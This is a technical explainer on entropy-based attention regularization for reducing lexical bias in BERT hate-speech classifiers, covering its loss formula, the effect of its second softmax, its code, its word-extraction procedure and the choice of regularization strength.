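With α = 1.0, the share of news articles wrongly flagged fell from 22% to 10%, about the same as with deletion, and the classifier caught more of the hateful posts on Gab. The smaller α gave the best F1 score, but its lead over plain BERT (1.6 points) is within the variation between runs. The gains were modest on posts from the white supremacist forum Stormfront, partly because plain BERT already classified 92.3% of the news articles correctly. The penalty also moved "Muslim" down 1,855 places in the Gab classifier's ranking of words by importance and raised words such as "poisoned" and "blamed".

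SOC does not need matched pairs, extra texts or group labels, so it requires less preparation than most data-based and projection-based methods. But the penalty is zero for any unlisted word, such as "commentator" in the football tweets, and a list compiled from one dataset may miss the words that cause errors in another. In Attanasio and colleagues' test on English misogyny, SOC with identity terms missing from its list had a subgroup AUC of 68.6%, below the 71.0% of untreated BERT. SOC with the full list reached 78.1%, and EAR, which uses no list, reached 80.1%.

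## The attention-entropy loss, step by step

EAR needs no word list because it penalises low attention entropy for every token of every training text. Attanasio and colleagues fine-tune BERT on the same labelled texts as usual and change only the loss. They tested the method on hate speech, but it would work for any classification task and any network that uses attention.

### Why wider attention should help

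Attanasio's doctoral thesis *Dissecting Deep Language Models* (2022), which has a chapter on EAR, illustrates the problem with the sentence "Girl, I adore you", which a fine-tuned BERT classifier labelled hateful because of the word "Girl". In the thesis's sketch of the attention weights, "Girl" attends mostly to itself, so its entropy is low, while "you" spreads its attention over the sentence.

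If "Girl" attends only to itself, its new vector is much the same in a compliment as in an insult, and the classifier can learn from it only how often texts with "Girl" are hateful. If the vector also contains some of "adore", it differs from the vector for "Girl" in an insult, and training can attach different labels to the two. Attanasio and colleagues therefore expect that putting more context into each token's vector will stop single words from determining the label.

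The argument assumes that attention entropy tracks how much context a token's vector contains, which is only partly true. In every layer, BERT adds the token's old vector to the output of the attention heads, so "Girl" keeps much of its own vector even if its attention is uniform. Also, after the first layer every vector contains some context, so a token can pick up much of the sentence by attending to a single other token.

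Some evidence for this second point comes from machine translation. *Understanding Neural Machine Translation by Simplification* (2019) compares an ordinary translation model with one that lacks an encoder, the part that mixes context into the vectors of the source words. Attention entropy was clearly higher in every layer of the model without the encoder. The paper's explanation is that attention spreads out to compensate for word vectors without context. If so, high entropy can indicate that context is missing, as well as help supply it.

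Bonaldi, Attanasio and colleagues (2023), in *Weigh Your Own Words*, found a more favourable result in another task. They took 200 pairs of hateful posts and machine-written replies from an earlier study, in which people had rated how specific each reply was to its post. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and recorded its attention as it processed these replies word by word. Replies with higher attention entropy tended to be more specific, with a rank correlation of 0.42. This is only a correlation, and it concerns a text generator rather than a classifier.

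Even so, they call it a strong assumption that uniform attention prevents overfitting to particular words. They also test an alternative penalty, which measures how far each attention row is from a target row where chosen words receive a fixed share of the attention. If the target spreads attention evenly over *T* tokens, this distance equals log *T* minus the attention row's entropy, so EAR amounts to the special case in which every token has the same target share (author's own derivation). The alternative penalty again requires someone to choose a list of words.

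### A measure from machine translation

Attanasio and colleagues take the entropy measure from Ghader and Monz's *What does Attention in Neural Machine Translation Pay Attention to?* (2017). A translation system assigns attention weights to the words of the source sentence for each word it produces. Ghader and Monz calculated the entropy of these weights to see how concentrated they were.

In Ghader and Monz's German-to-English system, nouns had some of the lowest attention entropies and verbs had higher ones. But the system predicted verbs more accurately than nouns on average, and Ghader and Monz concluded that translating a verb correctly depends on several parts of the source sentence. The useful amount of attention spread in translation therefore differs between kinds of words, whereas EAR pushes every token towards maximum entropy.

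The term "attention entropy" is older still. *Agreement-based Joint Training for Bidirectional Attention-based Neural Machine Translation* (2015) defines it for the same purpose, but treats low entropy as better. According to the paper, ordinary training connects a translated word to too many source words.

### From attention maps to a loss

For each training text, EAR works as follows:

1. Run BERT and keep its attention maps, one *T* × *T* table of weights for each of the 12 heads in each of the 12 layers.
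2. Drop the rows and columns of padding tokens, the filler that brings all texts in a batch to the same length.
3. In each layer $\ell$, average the weights over the heads: $\bar a^{\ell}_{ij} = \frac{1}{12}\sum_{h} a^{\ell h}_{ij}$.
4. Apply a softmax to each averaged row: $s^{\ell}_{ij} = e^{\bar a^{\ell}_{ij}} / \sum_k e^{\bar a^{\ell}_{ik}}$.
5. Calculate the entropy of each row: $H^{\ell}_i = -\sum_j s^{\ell}_{ij}\log s^{\ell}_{ij}$.
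6. Average over the tokens: $H^{\ell} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_i H^{\ell}_i$.
7. Sum over the layers, multiply by −α, and add the result to the cross-entropy loss.

The full loss is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_C - \alpha\sum_{\ell=1}^{12} H^{\ell}.$$

The number α is the regularisation strength. Because of the minus sign, higher entropy means a lower loss.

This example uses the four-token table for "women can vote too" from the background section and assumes that all heads and layers have the same attention weights. After step 4, the row for "women" has an entropy of 1.278 nats and each of the other three rows has 1.386. Their average is 1.359, and the sum over twelve layers is 16.31. With α = 0.01, EAR subtracts 0.163 from the loss. If the text is hateful and *p* = 0.9, the classification loss is 0.105 and the total is 0.105 − 0.163 = −0.058. A negative loss is harmless because training depends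 only on how the loss changes with the model's parameters.

Every step is differentiable, so the usual training procedure works without changes. The penalty also connects each layer directly to the loss, whereas the training signal from cross-entropy passes down through all the layers above. Attanasio and colleagues compare these connections to the skip connections of residual networks, which let information bypass layers.

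*T* counts the words, CLS and SEP, a separator token that BERT puts at the end of a text. Including SEP could matter because BERT models tend to place a lot of attention on it. *BEFT* (2025) plots the attention weights of BERT-base for one sentence from a film review. Most weights are close to zero, while the last token receives a large share of the attention. One sentence is weak evidence of how common this pattern is in hate-speech classifiers. Suppose that "women" places 0.90 of its attention on SEP and 0.02 on each of the other five tokens (CLS and the four words). The plain entropy of this row, without step 4, is 0.486 nats out of a possible 1.792. EAR penalises the row as highly concentrated, although it favours no word over any other. Some of the penalty may therefore act to move attention away from SEP, which has no obvious connection to bias.

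Averaging the heads also hides some concentrated attention. If one head's weights for the token "women" are (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) and the other eleven heads' weights are even, the averaged row is (0.31, 0.23, 0.23, 0.23). Its plain entropy is 1.377 nats, close to the maximum of 1.386, so the penalty would put very little pressure on the one head that concentrates on "women" (author's own calculation). Averaging can still be reasonable, because if every head attends to a different word, each head's entropy is low but the token as a whole draws on the full sentence.

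In a later version of the formula, Bonaldi and colleagues average the penalty over the layers instead of summing it. For a model with twelve layers, their α has to be twelve times as large to have the same effect, so 0.01 in the original formula corresponds to 0.12 in theirs. They also adapt EAR to GPT-2, where a token can attend only to itself and the tokens before it. The first token's row then has a single weight of 1, so its entropy is always zero.

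### The second softmax

The softmax in step 4 is odd because the averaged weights already form a probability distribution. Each head's row sums to one, so the average of the twelve rows does too. Zayed and colleagues, who follow the same procedure, write that the softmax ensures a probability distribution, and Bonaldi and colleagues write that it restores one. Neither explanation fits the formulas. Ghader and Monz apply the entropy formula directly to the attention weights. The step is unlikely to be a misprint, since Attanasio repeats it in the thesis.

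What the second softmax actually does is flatten the row. Averaged attention weights lie between 0 and 1, and the softmax exponentiates them, which gives numbers between 1 and 2.718. After this step, no token can have more than 2.718 times the weight of another. In the row for "women", the weight of 0.97 becomes

$$\frac{e^{0.97}}{e^{0.97}+3e^{0.01}} = \frac{2.638}{5.668} = 0.465,$$

and each weight of 0.01 becomes 0.178. The entropy rises from 0.168 to 1.278 nats. The table compares rows with and without the step (author's own calculations):

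| Attention row | Tokens | Entropy without second softmax | Entropy with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All weight on one token | 4 | 0 | 1.268 |
| 0.97 on one token, 0.01 on the rest | 4 | 0.168 | 1.278 |
| Even | 4 | 1.386 | 1.386 |
| All weight on one token | 120 | 0 | 4.779 |
| Even | 120 | 4.787 | 4.787 |

An even row has the highest entropy with or without the second softmax, so the penalty still pushes in the same overall direction. But the second softmax makes the possible increase in entropy much smaller. Making the row for "women" even would raise its entropy by 1.219 nats without the second softmax and by 0.108 with it, about an eleventh as much. For a row of 120 tokens with all its weight on one, the increase falls from 4.787 nats to 0.008, a factor of about 590. A developer who leaves out the second softmax and keeps the same α will therefore train with a much stronger penalty, and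 the difference grows with text length.

The flattening also makes entropies even harder to compare between sentences of different lengths. With the second softmax, the lowest possible entropy for *T* + 1 tokens is

$$\log(T+e) - \frac{e}{T+e},$$

which is always greater than log *T*, the highest possible entropy for *T* tokens (author's own derivation). For example, a row of four tokens with all its weight on one of them has an entropy of 1.268 nats, and a perfectly even row of three tokens has only 1.099. Training cannot change the length of a sentence, so this does not affect which way the penalty pushes. It does matter to anyone who wants to find suspicious words by looking for low entropy.

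The second softmax may have a practical use in code. During training, the widely used Hugging Face version of BERT returns its attention weights after dropout, which sets a random tenth of them to zero and scales up the others. The rows then no longer sum to exactly one, and any averaged weight of zero would make the logarithm undefined. The second softmax fixes both problems but flattens each row. Adding a tiny constant to each weight and dividing each row by its sum would also fix them, without the flattening (author's own observation).

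### What the code does

A single function in the released code, `compute_negative_entropy`, turns the attention maps into the penalty, according to the README reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Entropy-based Attention Regularization* (2022). The 2025 package FairLangProc has a function for the same purpose and credits the original repository as its source. FairLangProc's function averages the heads, drops the padding, and then multiplies the softmax of each row by the logarithm of that softmax. It therefore applies the second softmax, and the original function very probably does too, since the published formulas include it.

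Someone working only from the package's written description would implement a different loss. Pérez-Peralta and colleagues and FairLangProc's *In-processing* documentation page both give the penalty as the negative sum of the layers' entropies and do not mention a second softmax. Implementing that formula directly with the package's default strength of 0.01 would produce the much stronger penalty described above.

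FairLangProc drops the padding tokens before it applies the second softmax, and this order also matters. BERT gives padding tokens an attention weight of practically zero, but the softmax turns a zero into $e^0 = 1$ before it divides by the sum. If a program applied the softmax to a four-token sentence padded to 120 tokens and dropped the padding only afterwards, the four real tokens would together get less than 5% of the weight in the row for "women" (author's own calculation).

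### Adding the term to a training loop

Hugging Face is a company whose open-source library, *transformers*, many developers use to fine-tune BERT. In an ordinary training loop, the program passes a batch of texts and labels to the model, receives the cross-entropy loss, calculates its gradients and updates the weights. EAR changes the part between the first two steps and the gradients:

- The program tells the model to return its attention maps along with its predictions.
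- It passes these maps to the entropy function, together with the attention mask, which marks the tokens that are not padding.
- It multiplies the result by α and adds it to the cross-entropy loss.

The code adds the term because the function returns negative entropy. If it subtracted the term to match the minus sign in the written formula, training would reward concentrated attention.

The short example in the README won't run as written. It loads BERT without a classification layer and passes in a sentence without a label, so there is no cross-entropy loss to add the penalty to. To fix it, a developer has to load BERT's sequence classification version and supply the labels.

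FairLangProc packages the same steps as a model wrapper called `EARModel`. The wrapper requests the attention maps, calculates the penalty and returns the combined loss, so a developer can pass it to Hugging Face's standard `Trainer` in place of the original model without changing the rest of the program. It adds the penalty whenever it receives labels, including during validation. The validation loss of a classifier trained this way is therefore not comparable with that of plain BERT, and F1 or another measure based on the predictions is a better basis for choosing between them (author's own observation).

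The penalty is used only during training, and the trained model is a BERT classifier of the usual size. Three of the classifiers that Attanasio and colleagues trained with EAR, two for English and one for Italian, can be downloaded from Hugging Face's *Entropy-based Attention Regularization* page.

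## Which tokens the penalty acts on, and the words it exposes

EAR calculates the entropy of every attention row in every layer and weights all the rows of a text equally, without selecting particular words. It penalises any token that attends to few tokens, whether it is "Muslim", "football" or "the". The penalty does not depend on which tokens the row favours, so a token that attends only to a slur is penalised as much as one that attends only to a comma.

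Attanasio and colleagues average the entropies over a text's *T* tokens, so each row has a weight of α/*T*. With α = 0.01, that is 0.0005 in a 20-token post and about 0.00008 in a 120-token post, so an identity term's row counts for less in a longer text. The CLS row gets no extra weight, although the classification layer uses only the CLS vector and ignores the vectors that the other rows produce in the last layer. For a 30-token post, 29 of the 30 rows in that layer's penalty can therefore affect the prediction only indirectly, through weights that they share with the CLS row and through the layers below (author's own observation).

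### How the penalty changes a row

Let $a_j$ be the head-averaged attention weights in one row and $s_j$ the same weights after the second softmax. Since $\log s_j = a_j - \log\sum_k e^{a_k}$, the row's entropy is

$$H = \log\sum_k e^{a_k} - \sum_k s_k a_k.$$

The derivative of the first term with respect to $a_j$ is $s_j$. The derivative of the sum in the second term is $s_j + s_j(a_j - \sum_k s_k a_k)$. Subtracting gives the gradient of the entropy (author's own derivation):

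$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial a_j} = -s_j\Big(a_j - \sum_k s_k a_k\Big).$$

The sum in the brackets is a weighted average of the row's weights. EAR rewards entropy, so it pushes every weight above this average down and every weight below it up. For the row (0.97, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01) from the background section, the average is 0.457. The gradient is −0.239 for the large weight and 0.080 for each small one.

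Training cannot change attention weights directly, however. It changes the scores that go into attention's own softmax, and when one weight is close to 1, even a large change in its score barely moves it. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, give the relevant derivatives. A weight $a_j$ changes at the rate $a_j(1-a_j)$ with its own score and at the rate $-a_ia_j$ with the score of another token *i*. The table combines these rates with the gradient above for a row of four tokens, assuming that all heads have the same weights and change together (author's own calculations):

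| Weight on one token (the others share the rest equally) | Entropy gradient for that weight | Entropy gradient for that token's score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | −0.072 | −0.024 |
| 0.70 | −0.141 | −0.039 |
| 0.90 | −0.214 | −0.026 |
| 0.97 | −0.239 | −0.009 |
| 0.9999 | −0.249 | −0.00003 |

The penalty therefore acts most strongly on moderately concentrated rows and hardly at all on the most extreme ones. Leaving out the second softmax would strengthen the effect, but it would still fade, with the last column becoming −0.133 for a weight of 0.97 and −0.001 for 0.9999. If fine-tuning has already made a row put nearly all its attention on one word, EAR can do little to undo it. EAR is more likely to help if applied from the start of fine-tuning, before rows become that extreme.

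### A word's row and a word's column

A low entropy in the row for "women" means that "women" draws on few tokens. It does not mean that other tokens draw heavily on "women", which is a matter of the attention column. Consider the tokens CLS, "women", "can" and "vote", and suppose that every row is even except where stated:

| Attention pattern | Mean plain entropy (nats) | Weight of "women" in the CLS row | Column sum for "women" | Share of "women" in CLS after 12 layers |
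|---|---|---|---|---|
| All rows even | 1.386 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| "women" attends only to itself | 1.040 | 0.25 | 1.75 | 0.80 |
| CLS attends only to "women" | 1.040 | 1.00 | 1.75 | 0.40 |
| Every token attends only to "women" | 0 | 1.00 | 4.00 | 1.00 |

The two middle patterns have the same mean entropy, 1.040 nats, because each has one row with an entropy of 0 and three with 1.386. The second softmax raises both means to 1.357, so EAR still penalises them equally. But the word "women" goes straight to the vector that the classifier reads only when CLS attends solely to it. If this happens in the last layer, that layer's attention adds only the vector at the position of "women" to the CLS vector. The only information this adds about the rest of the sentence is what earlier layers mixed into the "women" vector.

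The last column of the table shows what happens if all twelve layers have the same pattern. It uses attention rollout, a method that *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) describes as one of the two standard ways to trace a transformer's output back to its input. Rollout averages each layer's attention matrix *A* with the identity matrix *I*, which stands for the old vector that each token keeps, and multiplies the results:

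$$\tilde{A} = \prod_{\ell=1}^{12}\frac{A^{(\ell)}+I}{2}.$$

By this measure, "women" attending only to itself is the worse pattern over twelve layers (author's own calculation). The word takes in no context, while the other tokens absorb more of the word in every layer, until it makes up 80% of the CLS vector. This supports Attanasio and colleagues' reasons for penalising a token's own row. The percentages are rough, because rollout ignores everything the network does to the vectors apart from attention weighting, but they do show that a word's influence can differ greatly at the same mean entropy.

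EAR can also act on a heavy column. If every token attends strongly to "women", entropy falls in all four rows, and the penalty discourages that concentration in each one. This is probably the most direct way EAR limits a word that dominates a sentence. It does not guarantee this effect for any particular word, and in later experiments some names still drew the most attention after training with EAR.

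### Finding words by their entropy

Attanasio and colleagues also use attention entropy to look for words that a classifier has overfitted. This is a separate procedure from the penalty, and it starts from a classifier trained without EAR:

1. Fine-tune BERT in the ordinary way.
2. Run the fine-tuned model on all its training texts and record the attention entropy of each word. If BERT splits a word into pieces, average the entropies of the pieces.
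3. Average the entropies of each word over all its occurrences.
4. Drop words that occur in 1% of the texts or fewer, and list the words with the lowest averages.

The code includes a notebook for this, which needs a saved model, according to the README on Ecosyste.ms. For the English misogyny data, with 4,000 training tweets, the cut removes any word that occurs in 40 tweets or fewer. These are the ten words with the lowest entropy in each dataset, with dashes for masked letters:

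| Dataset | Words |
|---|---|
| English misogyny | girls, womens–ck, hoes, c–ck, shut, stupid, hoe, p–ssy, trying, f–ck |
| Italian misogyny | pezzo (piece), bel, bella and bellissima (forms of "beautiful"), zitta (shut up), and five sexual or insulting words |
| MLMA, English tweets about several groups | shut, okay, and eight slurs or insults |

Many of these words are plausible sources of error. In the thesis, Attanasio found that a BERT classifier for the same English misogyny task labelled almost every test tweet containing "p–ssy" as misogynous. Its false positive rate was 93% on these tweets and 49% on the whole test set. "Trying" and "okay" are harder to explain, since neither has an obvious connection to hate.

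Only one of the 30 listed words, "girls", is among the 80 identity terms that the template test sets use to measure bias across the three datasets (author's own count). "Woman" and "women" are missing from the English list. A developer who looked only at these lists would learn almost nothing about the groups that the classifier might treat unfairly, though they would learn a lot about insults.

Attanasio and colleagues report that the listed words are strongly associated with the hateful class. "Womens–ck" occurs in hateful texts 97% of the time and "shut" 96%, two of the Italian words reach 97% and 95%, and one racial slur in MLMA reaches 92%. They also report that each listed word occurs in only 4.7% of texts on average, compared with 32.5% for the most frequent words. They conclude that the more strongly a word is associated with one class, the narrower the context that BERT uses to represent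 it.

These figures are weak evidence for that conclusion. They cover five of the 30 words and leave out "trying" and "okay". In the MLMA training data, 88% of tweets are hateful, so 92% is only slightly above the rate expected for a random word. The 97% and 96% are more striking, because about 45% of the English misogyny tweets are hateful. Showing a general relationship would require the association and entropy of all words, including words strongly associated with hate that have high entropy.

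Text length may also have a large effect on the ranking because of the second softmax. The possible entropies run from 2.953 to 2.996 nats in a 20-token tweet and from 3.666 to 3.689 in a 40-token tweet (author's own calculations). If the extraction uses the published definition of entropy without correcting for length, a word can appear on the list mainly because people use it in short tweets. That might explain why "okay" and "shut" are on the list. It could also produce the association with hate, if the hateful tweets in a dataset are shorter than the harmless ones. A simple correction would be to compare each word's entropy with the average of the other words in the same text.

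The row problem also affects the lists. When every token in a sentence attends to "women", the procedure records low entropy for "can" and "vote" too, and a reader can't tell from their scores that they attend to "women".

Attanasio and colleagues warn against treating the lists as complete. The words depend on the task, corpus, word frequencies and model, so a list may omit harmful terms and include harmless ones that are common in the sample. They discourage building new models on the extracted words alone and recommend the lists as a starting point for debugging. They also mention a small risk that someone could use the method on other data to extract private information or profile vulnerable groups.

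### Does low entropy mean harmful reliance?

Both the penalty and the word lists are based on the assumption that a classifier relies too much on a word when attention is concentrated. Since 2019, researchers have argued over the closely related question of whether attention weights explain a model's predictions.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested classifiers simpler than BERT. In most of them, a recurrent network (a BiLSTM) reads the text and gives each word a vector that also reflects the surrounding words, and a single attention layer then takes a weighted average of these vectors. Jain and Wallace compared each word's attention weight with its importance, measured by how sensitive the prediction is to the word. On film reviews, the average rank correlation was 0.37, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. When they replaced the recurrent network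 with one that processes each word separately, the correlation rose to about 0.65.

Attention weights are much more informative about individual words when the vectors contain no context. In BERT, every vector after the first layer contains some context, so a large weight on the position of "women" is partly a weight on other words in the text. The more EAR succeeds in mixing context into the vectors, the less informative its attention weights should be about individual words.

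Jain and Wallace also changed the attention weights of trained models and looked at the predictions. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted the word "waste". They found other weights that highlighted "was" and gave the same prediction, a probability of 0.01 that the review was positive. They concluded that attention weights should not be used to show which words are responsible for a prediction.

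Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, disagreed with Jain and Wallace, who had replaced a model's attention weights by hand, one text at a time. A model learns the parameters that produce its attention weights together with the rest of the network, and no trained model had produced these replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter added that attention can provide one explanation of a prediction even if others are possible.

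They backed this up by taking the attention weights from a trained recurrent classifier and using them in a much simpler network, which processes each word without seeing its neighbours. On film reviews, this network reached an F1 score of 0.905 with the classifier's weights, 0.888 with weights it learned itself and 0.863 with equal weights for all words. The classifier's weights therefore contained information about which words matter.

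The network with equal weights is also a counterexample to the idea behind EAR. Its attention has the highest possible entropy, but it classifies a review using only the individual words. Its F1 score of 0.863 was close to the full recurrent classifier's 0.902. Uniform attention does not prevent lexical overfitting, because a word's influence depends on its value vector as well as its weight. Suppose "women" has a value of 8 towards the hate score and three other words have a value of 0. With a weight of 0.25 each, the output is 2. A weight of 1 on "women" with a value of 2 gives the same output (author's own example). EAR penalises only the second arrangement, so a network could in principle avoid the penalty by spreading its attention evenly and enlarging the value vector.

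The counterexample shows that high entropy alone is not enough, but it does not show that EAR fails, because BERT has more ways to bring in context than this small network. The evidence on high weights is also mixed. In *Is Attention Interpretable?* (2019), Serrano and Smith removed words' contributions from the attention layer of text classifiers to see when the decision changed. According to *Explainability of Text Processing and Retrieval Methods* (2022), the words with the highest weights generally had more influence than those with the lowest, but many words often had to be removed before the decision changed.

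### Concentrated attention that does no harm

Much of the concentrated attention in BERT has little to do with content. In *What Does BERT Look At?*, Clark, Khandelwal and colleagues (2019) ran the base model on 1,000 Wikipedia passages, most 128 tokens long. In layers 6 to 10, more than half of all attention went to the two SEP tokens in each passage, compared with about 1/64 if attention had been spread evenly.

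Clark and colleagues suggest that a head attends to SEP when its function doesn't apply. For example, one head in layer 8 links direct objects to their verbs, and in that head, words that are not nouns mostly attend to SEP. Gradients support this reading, since changing the attention to SEP from layer 5 on has very little effect on BERT's output. EAR also penalises rows that concentrate on SEP, but penalising them probably does little to reduce reliance on any word.

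Other concentrated rows are useful. The head for direct objects finds the right verb 86.8% of the time, and another head in the same layer connects words such as "the" to their nouns with 94.3% accuracy. To distinguish "I hate women" from "women hate spam", a classifier needs to know who hates whom, and a row that links "hate" to its object provides that information. EAR averages over heads, which partly protects such a head.

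Clark and colleagues also found that most heads put little attention on the current token. In the last layer, attention from the CLS token was already broad, with an average entropy of 3.89 nats, the same as an even spread over 49 tokens. These results describe BERT before fine-tuning, and hate-speech training may change the patterns. But they do not support the idea that a word like "Girl" usually attends mostly to itself in BERT.

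Varre and colleagues (2026) suggest that low entropy can also arise when the task gives no reason for it. They study a simplified attention head that learns its scores and value vectors together. Training raises the scores of tokens whose value vectors help more than average to predict the correct label. Tokens with more weight then get larger updates to their value vectors, so they help even more. They prove that, with the logistic loss used in classification, this feedback eventually puts all the attention on one token, even though evenly spread weights could produce the same output. EAR pushes in the opposite direction because it lowers above-average weights.

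The proof relies on strong simplifications. It treats one head in isolation, starts from even attention and assumes that the loss always pushes the output in one fixed direction. Its bound on the other tokens' weights shrinks very slowly, roughly as the inverse of the logarithm of training time. These conditions differ from a few epochs of fine-tuning from BERT's pre-trained weights. Still, the result is a reason not to read low entropy as evidence that a model needed to rely on one word.

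Varre and colleagues then tested whether such concentration makes a classifier fragile. They gave each of four labels its own vocabulary and built every sequence from one label's words, so any single word identified the label. They trained small transformers on these sequences, then swapped the most-attended token of one sequence with that of a sequence from another class. In a model with one layer and one head, the swap easily reversed the prediction, although all the other tokens still came from the original label's vocabulary. This is very close to the failure that EAR is meant to prevent.

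The effect gradually disappeared with more heads and layers. Each head still concentrated on few tokens, but these tokens differed between heads, so the model as a whole drew on more of the sequence. The largest models tested on this task had two layers with up to four heads each, while BERT-base has 144 heads. The experiment is therefore good evidence that concentrated attention can make one word decisive in a tiny model, but it also gives reason to doubt that this happens in BERT.

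### Deleting a word as a more direct test

*Benchmarking Post-Hoc Interpretability Approaches for Transformer-based Misogyny Detection* (Attanasio, Nozza and colleagues, 2022), which has three of EAR's four authors, examines attention in misogyny classifiers and calls its value for explaining hate-speech detection questionable. Attanasio's thesis includes an example from this work, in which a fine-tuned BERT classifier labelled "You are a smart woman" misogynous, clearly relying on the word "woman". Deleting that word lowered the probability of misogyny by 0.48, while deleting any other word changed it by about 0.01 at most.

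The attention maps did not show this. In layer 3, one head concentrated on the word "a" and another did not. In layer 10, the same heads showed different patterns, with "smart" and "woman" standing out as a block. Attanasio found no consistent behaviour across heads and layers and discourages using attention to explain BERT-based misogyny classifiers.

Deleting words can also reveal influential ones that few developers would put on a list of identity terms. The same classifier gave "Ann is in the kitchen" a 0.53 probability of misogyny and "David is in the kitchen" 0.14. Deleting "Ann" lowered the first probability by 0.40, and deleting "kitchen" lowered it by 0.24. Later methods build on this kind of evidence by using attribution, an estimate of each word's effect on the prediction, to choose which words to suppress.

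Raising attention entropy may still reduce bias, since a penalty can improve a classifier even if the quantity it changes is a poor explanation of individual predictions. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) changed attention directly in language models that predict the next word. They added a bonus to the attention scores of articles, prepositions and punctuation, which they suspected helped the models keep track of context. The strongest bonus raised attention to these tokens by 16% to 24%. It had no effect on predictions in two models, a mixed effect close to zero in a third, and a possibly harmful effect in a fourth, which they tested with only two random seeds.

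Dangal and Shakya changed attention in already trained models, whereas EAR trains all of a classifier's weights under the penalty, so the rest of the network can adapt to the broader attention. Their result is therefore only indirect evidence against EAR, but a good reason to judge the method by its classifiers' errors rather than by how much their attention entropy rises.

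## What the regularisation strength trades off

The regularisation strength α determines how much extra classification loss is acceptable in exchange for more even attention. If α is 0, the penalty disappears and EAR is ordinary fine-tuning. If α is very large, training lowers the total loss more by evening out attention weights than by predicting labels correctly.

If every head in BERT attended evenly to all tokens, each head would output the average of the value vectors, which is the same for every token in the text. No head could link "hate" to its object, and "women" would get the same weight as a comma. BERT adds position information to each token before the first layer, so the classifier would still have some information about word order, but it could not use attention to select relevant words. When Zayed and colleagues evened out attention in classifiers they had already trained,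 performance fell, though those classifiers were not trained further to adapt to the change.

Even the largest α does not quite require every head to attend uniformly, because EAR measures only the entropy of the heads' average. If the average weight on every token is 1/*T*, one of the 12 heads can place up to 12/*T* on a single token, which is 0.6 in a 20-token post but only 0.1 in a 120-token post (author's own derivation). A strong penalty therefore constrains individual heads much less in short texts than in long ones.

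Work on other tasks suggests that broad attention can hurt performance. In *Entropy– and Distance-Regularized Attention Improves Low-Resource Neural Machine Translation*, Araabi, Niculae and Monz found that translation systems with plenty of training data often have sharply peaked attention, while systems with little data spread their attention over the whole sentence, which the paper treats as a fault to correct. *Regularizing the Entropy Landscape of Self-Attention* describes a penalty that works in the opposite direction to EAR, discouraging only excess entropy. It improved perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by up to 20% in models such as GPT-2. Both results concern models that generate text, which may need to pick out exact words more than a hate-speech classifier does.

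Bonaldi and colleagues used EAR to train GPT-2 to answer hateful posts. With beam search, which looks for highly probable replies, human ratings of how specific the replies were rose from 2.10 to 2.29 out of 5 for posts about groups missing from the training data, but the replies also became more repetitive (the repetition rate rose from 20.0 to 22.2). With another way of choosing words, and with all groups present in the training data, specificity fell from 2.62 to 2.45.

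### How researchers chose α

*Regularizing the Entropy Landscape of Self-Attention* makes the regularisation strength a learnable parameter, with a separate value for each head. This would not work with EAR's formula, which subtracts the entropy, multiplied by the strength α, from the loss. Because entropy is positive, training could keep lowering the loss just by raising α (author's own observation). Developers using EAR therefore have to set α by hand or try several values.

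Attanasio and colleagues tried regularisation strengths (α) of 0.0001, 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 and 1, each with 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 epochs. They settled on α = 0.01 and 20 epochs for all three of their datasets. Because they tuned the two settings together, they might have chosen a different α for shorter or longer training.

They do not say which measure decided the choice. Choosing by F1 score on the validation data would favour settings that are accurate on texts with the same skew as the training data. Choosing by bias on the template sentences would be closer to the method's purpose, but they would then have tuned and tested on the same sentences. The validation data were also small, at 10%, or about 400 tweets for English misogyny. An accuracy of 70% measured on 400 tweets has a standard error of 2.3 percentage points (author's own calculation), so neighbouring settings may have been hard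 to tell apart.

It is also unclear how thorough the search was. Attanasio and colleagues write that they trained ten random seeds per configuration, which would mean 250 runs per dataset for the full grid. But they report only 319 hours of computation in total, and their average times for BERT, SOC and EAR (7, 72 and 22 hours per dataset) account for 303 of those hours over three datasets. The remaining 16 hours are enough for about seven EAR runs at the reported speed (author's own calculation). Either the total leaves out the search or the search was much smaller than the full grid.

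Zayed and colleagues searched a wider range when they used EAR as a baseline, trying nine values from 0.000001 to 100. They chose the value with the best demographic parity among those that reduced the validation AUC by less than 3%. An AUC of 0.900, for example, could fall to just above 0.873. Their rule favours fairness, so it may select a much stronger penalty than a rule based on accuracy would.

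At the bottom of this range, training is practically ordinary fine-tuning. If EAR were still less fair than plain BERT on the test data, an overly strong penalty could not fully explain it, because the search could have chosen a negligible one. Some of the difference would have to come from random variation between runs or from a penalty strength that suited the validation data but not the test data.

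Neither group published results for each α, so there is no published curve showing how accuracy and bias change with it. Attanasio and colleagues report results only at 0.01. Attanasio's thesis uses the same grid and choice, and the code's README uses 0.01 in its example without comparing it with other values. Ecosyste.ms recorded no updates to the code between May 2022 and its last check in September 2025. Zayed and colleagues list the temperature settings they chose for their own method but not the α values for EAR.

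### How much the penalty can change the loss

The published formula does at least show how large the penalty's effect on the loss can be. The rest of this section is the author's own analysis. The largest possible improvement comes from changing every row from fully concentrated to perfectly even. With the second softmax, this raises the entropy of a row of *T* tokens by

$$\Delta(T) = \log T - \left[\log(e+T-1) - \frac{e}{e+T-1}\right].$$

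The part in square brackets is the lowest possible entropy for *T* tokens. The difference is 0.043 nats for 20 tokens and 0.008 for 120, and is close to 1/*T* for long texts.

Over twelve layers, the penalty can therefore change the loss by at most 12αΔ(*T*):

| α | Largest change, 20 tokens | Largest change, 120 tokens | In the original grid? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.00005 | 0.00001 | yes |
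| 0.01 | 0.005 | 0.001 | yes (chosen) |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.10 | yes |
| 100 | 51 | 9.7 | no |

A classifier that gives every text a probability of 0.5 has a cross-entropy loss of 0.693. At α = 0.01, the penalty's whole range is less than 1% of that loss. The realistic range is smaller because few attention rows start with all their weight on one token. If every row in a 20-token post puts half its weight on one token and spreads the rest evenly, making every row uniform lowers the loss by only 0.0008.

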